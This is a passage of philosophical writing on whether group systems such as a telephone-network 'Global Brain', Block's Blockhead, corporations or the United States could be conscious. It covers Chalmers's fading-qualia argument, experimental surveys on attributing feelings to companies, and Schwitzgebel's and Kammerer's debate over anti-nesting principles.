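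He argued by supposing the opposite. In his example, you are looking at something bright red, and a robot with your exact organization, built from silicon chips, has no experience at all. He then imagined a series of beings between you and the robot. In the first, one of your neurons is replaced by a chip that responds to its neighbours just as the neuron did. The second has two chips, and so on until no neurons remain. The organization never changes, so every being in the series talks and acts as you would. But you have experiences and the robot, by hypothesis, has none, so experience must be lost along the way.

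If experience vanished all at once, two beings would differ by a single chip, one with full and vivid experience and the other with none. Chalmers found it hard to believe that replacing one neuron could make such a difference.

Experience might instead fade gradually. A being halfway along would then have a dim version of your experience, perhaps seeing a tepid pink where you see bright red. It would still say that it saw bright red and be disposed to reason and act accordingly, since the chips pass on the same signals as the neurons did. It would be attentive, rational and functioning normally, yet wrong about almost everything it was experiencing. Chalmers thought this very implausible as well. If experience neither vanishes nor fades along the series, the robot at the end has experiences as vivid as yours.

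This does not rule out that the robot's experiences differ from yours, so that it has a blue experience where you have a red one. To address this, Chalmers imagined a silicon copy of part of your visual system, installed next to the original, with a switch that selects which of the two your brain uses. If the two produced different colour experiences, flipping the switch repeatedly would make your experience alternate between red and blue. You would never notice, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain. Chalmers found this so hard to believe that he thought we should reject the idea that the two circuits could produce different experiences.

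Philosophers had already imagined the same sort of operation with people in place of chips. Cuda (1985) described a man called Fred whose neurons are replaced by homunculi, tiny people who do the neurons' work, until none of the originals is left. He compared the Freds at each stage with a second series of Freds who keep their neurons but to whom everything else happens in the same way. If a partly replaced Fred loses his job, so does his counterpart. The counterparts also go onto the operating table and hear whatever the patients hear about the operations, though no surgeon touches their brains. Any difference between the two series must therefore come from the homunculi rather than from anything else that happens to Fred.

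To apply Chalmers's argument to the Global Brain, we can start with someone who has a toothache and replace her neurons with people on telephones. A small device at each gap would pick up signals from the neighbouring cells, ring the person in charge and deliver the result. Speed matters more here than in the complete network, where all the parts are slow and so keep pace with one another. In a brain that is half neurons and half telephonists, each remaining neuron would have fired about five times before a telephonist had finished the first of 7,000 calls. The brain would stop working unless the telephonists worked as fast as neurons or the neurons slowed down to match them. Suppose we allow one of these changes. If the finished system felt no pain, then somewhere between the first telephonist and the last, the toothache would have to vanish suddenly or fade while the patient went on complaining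 sincerely that it was as bad as ever. Anyone who finds both outcomes incredible should conclude that the finished system has a toothache.

The main objection is that the patient's introspection could miss a real change in her experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds nothing absurd in this, since the front of the brain would receive exactly the same input from the back whichever circuit was in use. If a person forms beliefs about her own toothache from signals elsewhere in the brain, and the replacement parts reproduce those signals perfectly, she will go on believing in a pain that is no longer there. Her sincere report cannot settle whether she is in pain, because Chalmers designed the case so that she would make it whether or not she felt anything.

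A defender of Chalmers can answer that ordinary mistakes about experience have recognisable causes, such as distraction, haste or brain damage, none of which affects this patient. Chalmers also claimed only that fading and dancing are very implausible, so showing that they are possible does not refute him. But a person who already suspects that telephonists cannot produce feelings can explain the patient's mistake by saying that something replaced the source of her feelings without changing her beliefs. Block had accepted the same result for his little men, who as a system might wrongly believe that they had a headache. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether believing that one is in pain involves the pain itself or only the signals that normally accompany it. Chalmers's series makes the second view harder to accept, because it concerns a person who began with real pains and never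 noticed losing them, but it does not show that the view is false.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not rescue the theory Block attacked, which holds that a feeling is identical to a functional state. A single possible exception would refute that theory. Chalmers calls his own position nonreductive functionalism, and holds that experience and organization are different things connected by laws of nature. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, explains that this allows for worlds with other laws, in which a system could have our organization and feel nothing. Chalmers's position is also compatible with the view that, in our world, only neurons and similar cells can realize the organization that consciousness requires. If no group of people could ever keep up with a brain, his principle may never apply to a group. We could use it to infer what a working Global Brain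 would feel, provided that one could exist in a world with our laws.

### Blockhead

All these arguments are about systems that work internally as we do. In 1981 Block described a machine that behaves like a person but works nothing like one internally. Later writers called such machines Blockheads.

The first version of the machine communicates only by typing. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out all those in which the second party talks sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point, and records them on tape. When someone types a greeting, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the second line. When the person types again, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines and replies with the fourth. It continues this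 way for an hour, replying sensibly to whatever the person types.

Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Block adds that the machine would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced its tapes, because it does so little with its input.

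The list of possible conversations would be impossibly long. Using deliberately arbitrary figures, Block supposes that there are about 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. He replies that the list's length does not matter, because behaviourists offered their view as an account of what mental words mean, and an account of meaning has to hold for any case we can coherently describe.

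Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson extend the machine to a whole life. A person's body can receive only a limited number of distinguishable combinations of stimuli, such as light and pressure, and make only a limited number of distinguishable movements. So there is, in principle, a tree that lists every stimulus that could reach a man called Jones at the first moment of his life, what he would do in response, every stimulus that could follow, and so on for 150 years. His Blockhead twin looks like him and has this tree on a chip in its head. If someone holds out a cup of tea, the twin looks up the entry for that moment, takes the cup and says thank you. It would also use the tree to pull its hand back from a scalding cup.

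If the verdict about Blockhead is right, behaviourism is false, because the twin has all of Jones's dispositions to behave, including his responses to things that will never happen, but has no thoughts. Older objections to behaviourism did not settle the case of intelligence. An actor can fake pain, but Block observed that it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Blockhead does so by taking its responses from a list.

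Functionalism fares better than behaviourism because, on a functionalist view, having a mind also depends on what happens between input and output. If Jones believes that the dentist is shut on Thursdays and learns that today is Thursday, the two beliefs together cause him to believe that the dentist is shut today. Blockhead's entries were all on its chip before anything happened to it, so earlier events determine which entry it uses but not what that entry contains. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that sends the cook to another page for the sauce. The duck recipe affects what the cook does next, but it did not cause anyone to write the sauce recipe. Since Blockhead lacks the causal relations that make up thinking, an ordinary functionalist can agree that it has no mind. Besides behaviourism, the example refutes only a very thin version of functionalism,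 which requires only that a creature's insides produce the right output for each input.

McDermott (2013) disputes this verdict in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He argues that the table need not come from programmers acting out conversations. If scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it, step by step, into an enormous table with the same responses. He sees this conversion as a kind of optimization and thinks we should grant the table whatever mental states we grant the original program. In his view, people dismiss the table because they look at the simple device that searches it and ignore the table as a whole. Lycan made a very similar point about the little men. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that an input-output architecture comparable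 to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, regardless of the internal structure that supports it.

McDermott's conversion may not preserve everything that matters. A functionalist can grant that the original program thinks and still say that the conversion removed its thinking, because it replaced interacting processes with their stored results. A printed book of logarithms was produced by calculation, but it does not calculate when someone opens it. If this is right, the thinking took place while the table was being made, and Blockhead only looks up the results.

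Block also used Blockhead against functionalists. Some of them had said that if a close friend turned out to have a head full of little men, they would still consider the friend intelligent, because internal differences that do not affect behaviour are irrelevant to intelligence. Blockhead shows that such differences can be relevant, so they cannot use this defence. Similarly, the Global Brain's polite behaviour does not prove that it thinks. Critics later made this point against the idea that behaviour is enough for moral status.

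The Global Brain's defenders can also appeal to its organization, and Block concedes more to them here than his reputation suggests. He says that some systems of little men who manipulate symbols are intelligent. He thinks we are justified in calling other such systems unintelligent because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states. He doubts, for example, that a computer would think if it merely held a description of all your neurons and calculated how they would change, because manipulating a description of thinking is not obviously thinking. This doubt might apply to the android in the first stage of Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's story, which runs a neuron-by-neuron program. It applies less to the telephone network, because the network has a separate person for every neuron, and when one neuron would have excited another, one person actually rings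 the other's phone.

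## Experiments on whether people think groups can feel, from 2008

Block's argument, several of the replies to it and Köhler's choice between a human being and the Global Brain all appeal to what "we" find absurd or obvious. For a long time, "we" meant the philosophers who wrote the papers and the people they talked to. In the 2000s, experimental philosophers began surveying other people to test such claims. They asked mostly about companies, which people already talk about as if they had plans and opinions.

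### A company that believes but feels no joy

In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz set out to show that people with no training in philosophy distinguish phenomenally conscious states from other mental states, and attribute only the other states to groups. They asked respondents to rate ten sentences about an invented firm called Acme Corp. from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences said Acme had beliefs, intentions and similar states, and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five said it had feelings and experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain, and their averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.7.

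Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, reviewed these results and then tried the same ten sentences on 51 University of Pittsburgh students. They gave another 22 people a list of things Acme had done, half of which only an individual could do. These are some of the average ratings.

| What the sentence credits Acme Corporation with | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
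|---|---|
| Intending to release a new product this January | 6.5 |
| Believing that its profit margin will soon increase | 5.8 |
| Experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.0 |
| Experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| Getting depressed | 1.9 |
| Feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
| Building a new factory | 6.7 |
| Having insomnia | 2.0 |
| Eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2 |

The gap between thinking and feeling appeared again, but the last three rows suggest a more ordinary explanation than a belief about consciousness. A company eating a burrito sounds weird because companies have no mouths. Sytsma and Machery proposed that a joyful company may sound weird for the same kind of reason, since it cannot smile or laugh. Someone could therefore give exactly these ratings without ever having thought about phenomenal consciousness.

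Knobe and Prinz had tried to answer this objection in advance. They imagined that Microsoft had a department that monitored cash flow and warned the other departments when it fell too low. The other departments would then all stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. They argued that this state would have much the same causes and effects as depression. Sytsma and Machery replied that respondents had no reason to imagine Acme working like this. They also pointed out that people recognise depression partly by symptoms that companies can't have, such as sleeplessness, changes of appetite and headaches.

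They then put the cash-flow story to 48 students. In their version, a stockbroker describes this arrangement at Acme and advises investors to wait, either because the company "is depressed" or because it "is feeling depressed". The average ratings were 4.1 and 4.0, almost exactly the scale's midpoint. Respondents seem to have been unsure what to make of the broker's use of "depressed", and adding "feeling" made no detectable difference. But the sample was small. Sytsma and Machery calculated that the test had about a three in four chance of detecting a large difference, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

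Their objection matters a good deal for the Global Brain because its robot can laugh, moan and rub its jaw. If people deny that Acme feels joy because it cannot show it, that is no reason to expect them to say the same of the robot.

### The word "feeling"

Knobe and Prinz also ran a test that seemed to avoid this problem by comparing two descriptions of the same company. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3, while "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" averaged 1.9. For regret, the averages were 6.1 without "feeling" and 2.8 with it. They concluded that people will call a company upset but do not think it can feel upset.

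The sentences also differ in that only the one without "feeling" mentions what Acme is upset about. When Sytsma and Machery moved the court's ruling to the other sentence, the result reversed. "Is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 3.9 and "is upset" averaged 3.0, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The regret sentences moved in the same direction, but by an amount that could easily be chance. One of them read, in full, "Acme Corporation regrets," and this incomplete wording probably affected the ratings.

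Between them, the two experiments cover all four combinations.

| | Upset | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| With a reason, without "feeling" (Knobe and Prinz) | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| With a reason, with "feeling" (Sytsma and Machery) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| No reason, without "feeling" (Sytsma and Machery) | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| No reason, with "feeling" (Knobe and Prinz) | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Read this way, the figures suggest that giving a reason makes a sentence sound more natural and that the word "feeling" makes it sound less so. The comparison is rough because different people gave the ratings, and the Pittsburgh respondents seem to have rated more strictly.

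In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Arico (2010) tested the four combinations together. He wrote sentences about twelve groups, including McDonalds, the F.B.I., a sorority and a battalion, and matching sentences about individuals. In one set, the Giants, a football team, "felt proud" or "were proud", with or without the explanation that they had won the Super Bowl. His statistics imply that there were 61 respondents, 29 of whom rated the sentences about groups.

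Taking out "feeling" made no significant difference to those 29 people's ratings. Adding a reason or a setting made a clear difference for sentences about groups, but sentences about individuals sounded equally good either way. People apparently want to know what has upset McDonalds, but need no further details when they hear that Donald is feeling upset.

Arico took this as evidence against the idea that people are especially reluctant to say that groups are conscious. His sentences are not well suited to showing that, because he classed a state as nonphenomenal whenever the sentence left out words like "feeling" and "experiencing". By that standard "The battalion is in excruciating pain" does not describe an experience, although pain is the standard example of one. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggested to Arico that people may hear both versions as being about feelings. Arico disagreed,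 but almost every state on his list is an emotion, an urge or a sensation. The closest to plain thinking is an art history department "strongly considering a purple square". His results therefore show that the word "feeling" is a poor marker of consciousness, but they do not address the difference between saying that a company expects higher profits and saying that it is in pain.

### The group or its members

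Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally interpret sentences about a group's mental states as being about its members, just as someone who says that the class has flu means that the pupils have it. If the Giants felt proud after the Super Bowl, the players presumably did too, and perhaps people who say that the team felt proud mean only that the players did.

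This would undermine the ratings, high or low, as evidence about group minds. Someone who accepts that the battalion is in excruciating pain from the attack may be thinking of wounded soldiers, and someone who rejects the idea of Acme in pain may be wondering which of its employees got hurt. Neither would have considered whether the group itself could feel anything, which is the only question that arises about the Global Brain. When its robot says that its jaw aches, nobody takes this as a report of pain in the several billion telephonists.

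Other findings count against this reading, at least for intentions and blame. Knobe found that people are more willing to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. *The Group Knobe Effect* found the same pattern in judgments about groups, and it persisted in several experiments that attributed the intentions, praise and blame to the group without passing them on to its members. Waytz and Young (2011), in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, found that the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its members. If talk about a group's mind were shorthand for talk about its members' minds, the two should rise and fall together.

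Evidence from brain scans is harder to use. In *Finding the Mind in the Body*, Knobe (2011) describes how he, Anna Jenkins, David Dodell-Feder and Rebecca Saxe scanned people reading sentences about what companies intend. The readers showed activity in regions associated with thinking about other minds, particularly the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?* describes another experiment, in which participants read short stories and picked the emotion that best matched their response. Their brain activity was almost the same when they judged companies as when they judged people. This makes it less likely that people treat companies as mere objects. But anyone who took the sentences to be about employees would also be thinking about minds, so we cannot tell from the scans whose minds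 the readers were thinking about.

People may well treat a group's intentions and feelings differently. A board can vote for a merger that most employees oppose, so people can say "the company intends to merge" without meaning that each employee does. It is harder to think of an everyday situation in which a company would be sad while everyone in it was cheerful.

### Respondents in Hong Kong

Block's example uses the population of China, which raised the question of whether people in China share his reaction. Sarkissian, Huebner and Bruno (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, compared Americans with students on English-taught courses at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Everyone took the survey in English, and one sentence in it was about an American pop trio: "Destiny's Child is feeling insecure after its poor performance last night." Like the Americans,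 the Hong Kong students rated groups and individuals differently, but the difference was smaller.

Earlier research gave some reason to expect this. The philosophy blogger Soyo_Kim (2025) reproduces a passage in which Sarkissian and colleagues discuss this research, by the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima and his team. It found that when Western respondents think about who can act, they see an individual as more of a single entity than a group, while East Asian respondents do not. If people's ideas about what counts as one agent depend partly on where they grew up, their ideas about what can have a mind may too.

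Sarkissian and colleagues conclude that the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a group is to some extent specific to a culture, and that appealing to it tells us nothing about the nature of consciousness. The evidence supports the first conclusion, but the second goes too far. Respondents in both places leaned the same way, and a difference in how far they leaned doesn't show which of them, if either, was right. A survey also can't refute Block's argument from the differences between his system and us, although it does make it harder for a philosopher to rely only on the claim that everybody finds the idea absurd.

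### Made of people, or not made of flesh

If people do think a company cannot feel, they might think so because it consists of people or because it has no living body. The Global Brain has both features.

To look into this, Knobe and Prinz asked respondents about a chair that a sorceress has given a mind. The chair thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when people carry them out badly. Respondents gave the chair an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 for whether it could feel happy or sad, and gave Acme 1.8. Since a chair is physically nothing like a human being, Knobe and Prinz suggested that people may follow a rule against attributing feelings to agents made of other agents. Putnam deliberately adopted a similar rule to exclude swarms of bees, but these respondents would be following it without having heard of it.

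Sytsma and Machery replied that the chair is an individual and behaves like one, so respondents probably assumed that it could show happiness and sadness. They added that the story explicitly says the enchanted chair has a mind, whereas Acme was not enchanted.

Two other comparisons make the restriction look less important. In an article for *Scientific American*, Knobe reports that people attributed exactly the same pattern of mental states to God as to the Google Corporation, though few of them can have thought of God as a group. In *Finding the Mind in the Body*, he describes studies by Bryce Huebner in which participants imagined a robot that behaved exactly like a human on every psychological test. They agreed that the robot believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. They gave it much the same kind of mind that people give to companies,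 even though it had no people inside it.

Knobe thinks people are reluctant to attribute feelings to groups because groups lack a biological body. He and several psychologists showed people photographs of the same models clothed and naked, and asked how capable each model was of various mental states. People rated the naked models as more capable of fear and pleasure, and less capable of planning and self-control. But a body can't be the whole explanation, because people also attribute feelings to a chair under a spell. People may look for some sign of feeling and accept different signs in different cases, such as the chair's spell or the models' bare skin.

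Huebner's robot is the closest of these cases to the Global Brain, and it raises a difficulty for Köhler's story, in which a visitor changes their mind after learning about the telephones. If people already doubt that a robot feels when they think it runs on ordinary electronics, learning about the telephones may change their view less than the story suggests. But Huebner's participants only imagined a robot, and someone who had just had a long conversation with one over tea might respond differently.

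### Anger without sympathy

Köhler's premise is that our judgments about moral status follow our judgments about mind. Psychologists have a similar theory about how people actually decide what matters morally, and LaTourelle (2022) calls it the received view in the field. In its best-known form, people judge a thing's moral standing by whether they think it can feel pleasure and pain. According to an abstract carried by National Affairs, the evidence for this is mixed and comes overwhelmingly from Western participants.

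Companies are a useful test because people seem to think they can have intentions but not experiences such as pain. Rai and Diermeier (2015) found this in four experiments, reported in *Corporations are Cyborgs*. Participants got angry at companies that did wrong but did not sympathize with companies that were victims, and they felt less sympathy for an organization than for its chief executive. Their sympathy varied with how much capacity for experience they saw, as expected if people feel sorry only for things they think can suffer.

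This supports Köhler in that participants adjusted their concern to the kind of mind they thought they were dealing with. But it also complicates his case, because doubting that a company could feel was enough for them to stop caring about it, even while they still thought of it as having aims. Someone who would switch off the Global Brain without hesitation might therefore do so only because they think it feels nothing. That reaction is compatible with Köhler's Orthodoxy, but it doesn't support his claim that the system seems to have no mental states at all.

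Sympathy is also not the same as moral status, since people can feel nothing for a stranger and still think it wrong to kill him. And the statistics do not show which judgment comes first, because a person who already dislikes companies may see less feeling in them for that reason. Quintelier (2022), in *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too*, asked about moral standing directly. Quintelier predicted that people would see more feeling in firms run for the benefit of everyone they affect than in firms run for profit, and would therefore give them higher moral standing. As the title indicates, the results supported this prediction.

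How much feeling people see in an organization depends heavily on how it is described. In experiments from 2023, some participants read about a dollar store whose employees readily express emotion and want customers to feel cared for. Others read about a dollar store whose employees are strategic and want to serve customers efficiently. Participants saw the first store's mind as more like a human being's. The same researchers found that an organization could score as high as a person for experience if its members and goals were emotional enough. They noted that earlier work had relied on for-profit corporations, which people associate with competition and calculation, so Acme may have been an unlucky choice. Another possibility is that readers of the warmer description were thinking about the warm employees, as Phelan and colleagues would expect.

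Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan instead compared companies with other things in "Corporate insecthood" (2022). Harper's Magazine (2022) printed some of the results, which place organizations on a scale of personhood with human beings at the top. Amazon ranked level with an ant, Microsoft with a microbe, Pfizer with a houseplant, Doctors Without Borders with a dolphin, and the American Civil Liberties Union with a corpse. According to Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person*, the average corporation was about as much like a person as an ant is. Many people would hesitate to call a living thing like an ant worthless, so this position is low but not the bottom of the scale. Asking about "companies" in general also hides large differences between them, since Disney ranked level with a bird and Exxon with a computer.

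Judgments about wrongdoing do not always fit the theory neatly. *Anti-Egalitarians Are Lenient Toward Corporate Misconduct* (2025) examined why people who favour social hierarchy are more lenient toward companies that misbehave, and found mixed evidence that the minds they attribute to companies explain this leniency. Political attitudes can apparently affect how people treat a company even when their view of its mind does not explain the difference.

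Even perfectly consistent results about companies would be weak evidence about the Global Brain. Employees understand most of what their company does and argue about what it should do next, and some of them usually make its decisions. The people in the telephone network need no such understanding, and nothing in Acme corresponds to a neuron. To measure the reaction Köhler describes, an experimenter would need to introduce the robot first and ask participants what it can think, what it can feel and whether it would be wrong to destroy it. Half of the participants would then learn about the telephones and the other half about an ordinary computer, and everyone would answer again. If the first group lowered its answers about moral status more than the second, but only as far as it lowered its answers about mind, that would be good evidence for Köhler's premise. Asking about thinking and feeling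 separately would also show which of the two participants doubted after learning about the telephones.

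## Whether a real nation could be conscious, from 2015

Surveys can show whether people believe that groups have feelings, but those beliefs could be wrong. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States probably has experiences of its own, in addition to those of its members. He uses "materialism" to mean the view that people have experiences because the matter they are made of is organized in the right way, with no immaterial soul involved. He uses "the United States" to mean one large, scattered object with people among its parts.

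### From rabbits to the United States

The argument has six steps.

1. Rabbits are conscious. Their bodies and nervous systems are so much like ours that a materialist has good reason to think so.
2. Aliens who evolved naturally and behave much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked very differently. Denying this would be prejudice in favour of Earth.
3. The mind of such an alien could depend on body parts that are far apart, or on a great many small animals. Neither fact is a reason to deny that the alien is conscious.
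4. Since a rabbit is conscious without being clever, a scattered or composite being does not have to be clever either.
5. The United States is a composite being with all the kinds of features that materialists usually think make brains conscious, and it has them at least as fully as a rabbit does.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two imaginary species. The first, Sirian supersquids, are sea creatures as intelligent as humans, with brains distributed among a thousand tentacles and nerves that carry light instead of electrochemical signals. A supersquid can detach its tentacles and send them hunting across the sea while they keep exchanging signals, so it still thinks as a single animal. One supersquid has learned English well enough to pass for human in conversation.

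Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths. They make friends, hold political office and love Shakespeare, but think at about a tenth of our speed. Instead of neurons, their heads and humps contain ten million insects, each with its own senses and nervous system. No insect knows anything about Shakespeare. The anthead's opinions of the plays come from interactions among the insects, much as ours come from interactions among our neurons.

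Most people who met an anthead would think it was conscious, and might still think so after learning about the insects. But they would think so because antheads talk and act like people, which the United States does not do. The argument therefore depends mostly on its fifth step.

Schwitzgebel begins with how much information Americans exchange. He estimates that the human brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. The United States has only about 3 × 10^8 people, but a human eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells, and most of what Americans look at is the work of other people. If one three-hundredth of this visual stimulation counts as information passing from person to person, the country also has about 10^14 connections.

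The comparison overstates the case for the United States, because a million people watching the same broadcast receive a million copies of one message, and most of them do nothing with it that affects anyone else. Schwitzgebel agrees that the quantity of information is not enough, since an enormous download would not be conscious. A conscious system presumably has to use its information to pursue goals, and perhaps to monitor itself.

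Schwitzgebel thinks the United States responds intelligently to its surroundings and monitors itself. It expanded westward as its population grew, and it went to war after the attacks of September 2001. Its army goes around a mountain instead of walking into it. It watches for asteroids, counts its own members in a census and announces its positions to other countries. It can report some of its internal states, such as who won the last election, but not others, such as how many foreign spies have infiltrated the CIA. He asks whether all this shows less intelligence than a hamster has.

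A materialist could reject the first step and say that only creatures with language are conscious. This would exclude rabbits and human infants, but it might not exclude the United States, which uses English to threaten and reassure other countries. Dennett objected that the word "conscious" would mislead people when applied to something so unlike a human being. Schwitzgebel replied that we can call the country conscious without claiming to know what it feels like for it to enforce an embargo.

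He does not insist on the conclusion. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), the blog post announcing the paper's first version, he said that readers might accept the conclusion, give up materialism, look for a good reason to resist the inference, or come to distrust this kind of metaphysics altogether.

### A nation and a copy of a brain

It is much harder for a functionalist to deny that the Global Brain is conscious than to deny that Schwitzgebel's nation is. The Global Brain copies a human brain neuron by neuron, so it has whatever organization makes a human being conscious, and a functionalist can say so without knowing what that organization is. Because no American corresponds to a neuron, a functionalist can conclude that the United States is conscious only after deciding which features of a brain matter and finding them in the country.

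Schwitzgebel notes that D. H. M. Brooks imagined a "Brain City" whose inhabitants mimic the full neuronal structure of a brain. Brooks, Lycan and Huebner all accept that a group could be conscious under conditions like these, but they refrain from saying that any existing group is.

In other ways the United States is a better candidate for consciousness than Block's artificial body. Nobody built it to imitate a conscious being, whereas Block had argued that the best explanation for his artificial body's wincing is that its makers copied us. The nation can also keep up with its surroundings, unlike a robot run by telephone, because it deals with other countries over weeks and years.

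Block's point does apply to statements made on a nation's behalf, though. When a spokesperson announces that America is outraged, a person who knows how outraged people talk has chosen the words, so the announcement is poor evidence that anything other than people is outraged. The country's behaviour is better evidence, but one can still ask how much of it is explained by the minds of its citizens.

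### Who does the thinking

In correspondence with Schwitzgebel, Chalmers raised but did not endorse the objection that the United States may not be conscious because its abilities come mostly from the abilities of individual Americans and only to a small extent from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel illustrates the idea with an anthead run by two little people who sit in its hump and talk. They do nearly all the thinking, so it would be natural to say that they are conscious and the anthead is not.

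He replies that ordinary brains also delegate. A rabbit's visual system may do most of the processing needed to detect a snake and then pass on the result, yet the rabbit is conscious. He adds that 300 million people exchanging huge amounts of information are very different from two people chatting. The rabbit example shows that a conscious animal can have capable parts, but those parts are far less capable than the rabbit. The objection has force because an American, by contrast, understands Shakespeare, tax law and the threat from asteroids at least as well as the country does.

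This objection does not apply to the Global Brain. Each telephonist only has to follow a list, which takes almost no intelligence, so whatever the robot can do comes from the pattern of calls. If consciousness depends on abilities that arise from relations between the parts, the Global Brain is a much stronger candidate than any country.

Fred Dretske, another philosopher who corresponded with Schwitzgebel, proposed that a conscious being's representations must be natural, a restriction that can favour the nation instead. A column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it as a thermometer, and that use does not make it conscious. Dretske himself thought the United States fails this test because its representations depend on the conscious states of others. Schwitzgebel answers that the citizens are parts of the country, not outside users, and that its ways of representing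 the world developed from within.

In an earlier version of Dretske's test, representations fail if they derive from the purposes of a thing's designers, builders or users. The Global Brain might fail this version, because somebody wrote the lists in order to copy a brain. Its defenders would have to say that once the network is running, its states represent a cup of tea because of their causal links to the tea, whatever the designers intended. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's emphasis on the robot's natural links to its surroundings supports this answer.

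### Kammerer's principle

Schwitzgebel's blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) describes the two options for a materialist who wants to hold that human beings are conscious and nations are not. One is to find a structural feature that individuals have and groups lack. The other is to adopt an anti-nesting principle, a rule that one conscious thing cannot have others as parts. Putnam proposed an early example to rule out swarms that feel pain. Block's case of a colonist whose body gradually fills with tiny people is a counterexample to such rules.

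François Kammerer tried to state a rule that avoids the counterexamples in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). According to his Sophisticated Anti-Nesting Principle, a whole lacks a conscious state that its organization would normally give it if two conditions both hold:

- **Condition A.** A part of the whole has a role that requires the part to have conscious mental states about the whole, such as beliefs about what it is or what it should do.
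- **Condition B.** If no part played a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have an organization sufficient for the conscious state.

Kammerer applies his principle to the earlier cases. The insects in an anthead have no thoughts about the anthead, and neurons could do their jobs, so the anthead can be conscious. Block's tiny people may know whose brain they have joined, but a neuron could do what each of them does, so their host stays conscious too. Americans have thoughts about the United States. Kammerer says that if things without such thoughts replaced them all, the country would lose the complex behaviour that made it a candidate for consciousness. Under his principle, the country is therefore not conscious.

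The principle applies to one conscious state at a time. Suppose the tiny people in your head decide to make you talk about a theorem too difficult for any human being, and you can do so only if they keep intervening. Kammerer says you would still see, hear and feel as before, but the tiny people, not you, would understand the theorem, and you would have no conscious thoughts about it.

He does not discuss the Global Brain, but his reasoning about Block's tiny people also applies to it. Dialling numbers from a list requires no thoughts about the robot, and a neuron does the same job without any thoughts. The Global Brain therefore meets neither of the principle's conditions, so a functionalist who adopts the principle to avoid concluding that the United States is conscious still has to accept that the Global Brain is. Putnam's stricter rule seems to rule out consciousness in both.

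Kammerer defends the principle as a form of Occam's razor. We should not call a thing conscious if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behaviour. That is why nobody thinks a puppet is conscious, however lively it looks when a puppeteer is working the strings.

### Leo and the Tonga Trench

In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) replied with a case in which the principle gives an odd result. Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds through which the group sees one sector of the Tonga Trench. On Monday he does this without knowing that the group is conscious. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and about to stop, but he thinks of the group going blind in that sector and feels obliged to continue. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that thought to keep him going.

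The feeds are the same on all four days, but on Wednesday Leo does his part only because he has a conscious thought about the group. If that means his role requires the thought, the group stops seeing the sector on Wednesday and starts again on Thursday, with no change in anything it does or reports. In the Global Brain, a telephonist who goes on dialling only because she pities the robot could likewise take away part of its experience.

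Kammerer could answer that the principle concerns whether the job requires such thoughts, not whether Leo happens to need them that day. Leo did the same job on Monday without them. This seems a fair reading of the principle, but Schwitzgebel argues that it creates another problem. Suppose beings who act exactly like Americans replaced all the Americans, each consciously directed by a crowd of smaller people inside it. By Kammerer's own principle, the replacements might have no conscious thoughts about the United States, yet they would do everything Americans do. No job in the country would then strictly require conscious thoughts about it, and condition A might never hold. Kammerer needs a standard between these readings, and Schwitzgebel doubts that any such standard avoids every case like Leo's.

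Schwitzgebel also questions the appeal to simplicity. Saying that an army landed on a beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital is much simpler than explaining the landing through the motives of every general, sergeant and private, so simplicity can favour explanations at the level of the group. And if lower-level explanations always made higher-level ones unnecessary, the activity of your cells might explain your behaviour without any need to mention your mind.

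He also objects that the principle allows other groups to be conscious, perhaps even the United States as he defines it. His United States probably includes people's computers but not the land, and he doubts that people have that object in mind when they think about their country. This doubt is his weakest point, because Kammerer could extend condition A to thoughts about the government or the nation, which seem close enough.

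### Workspaces

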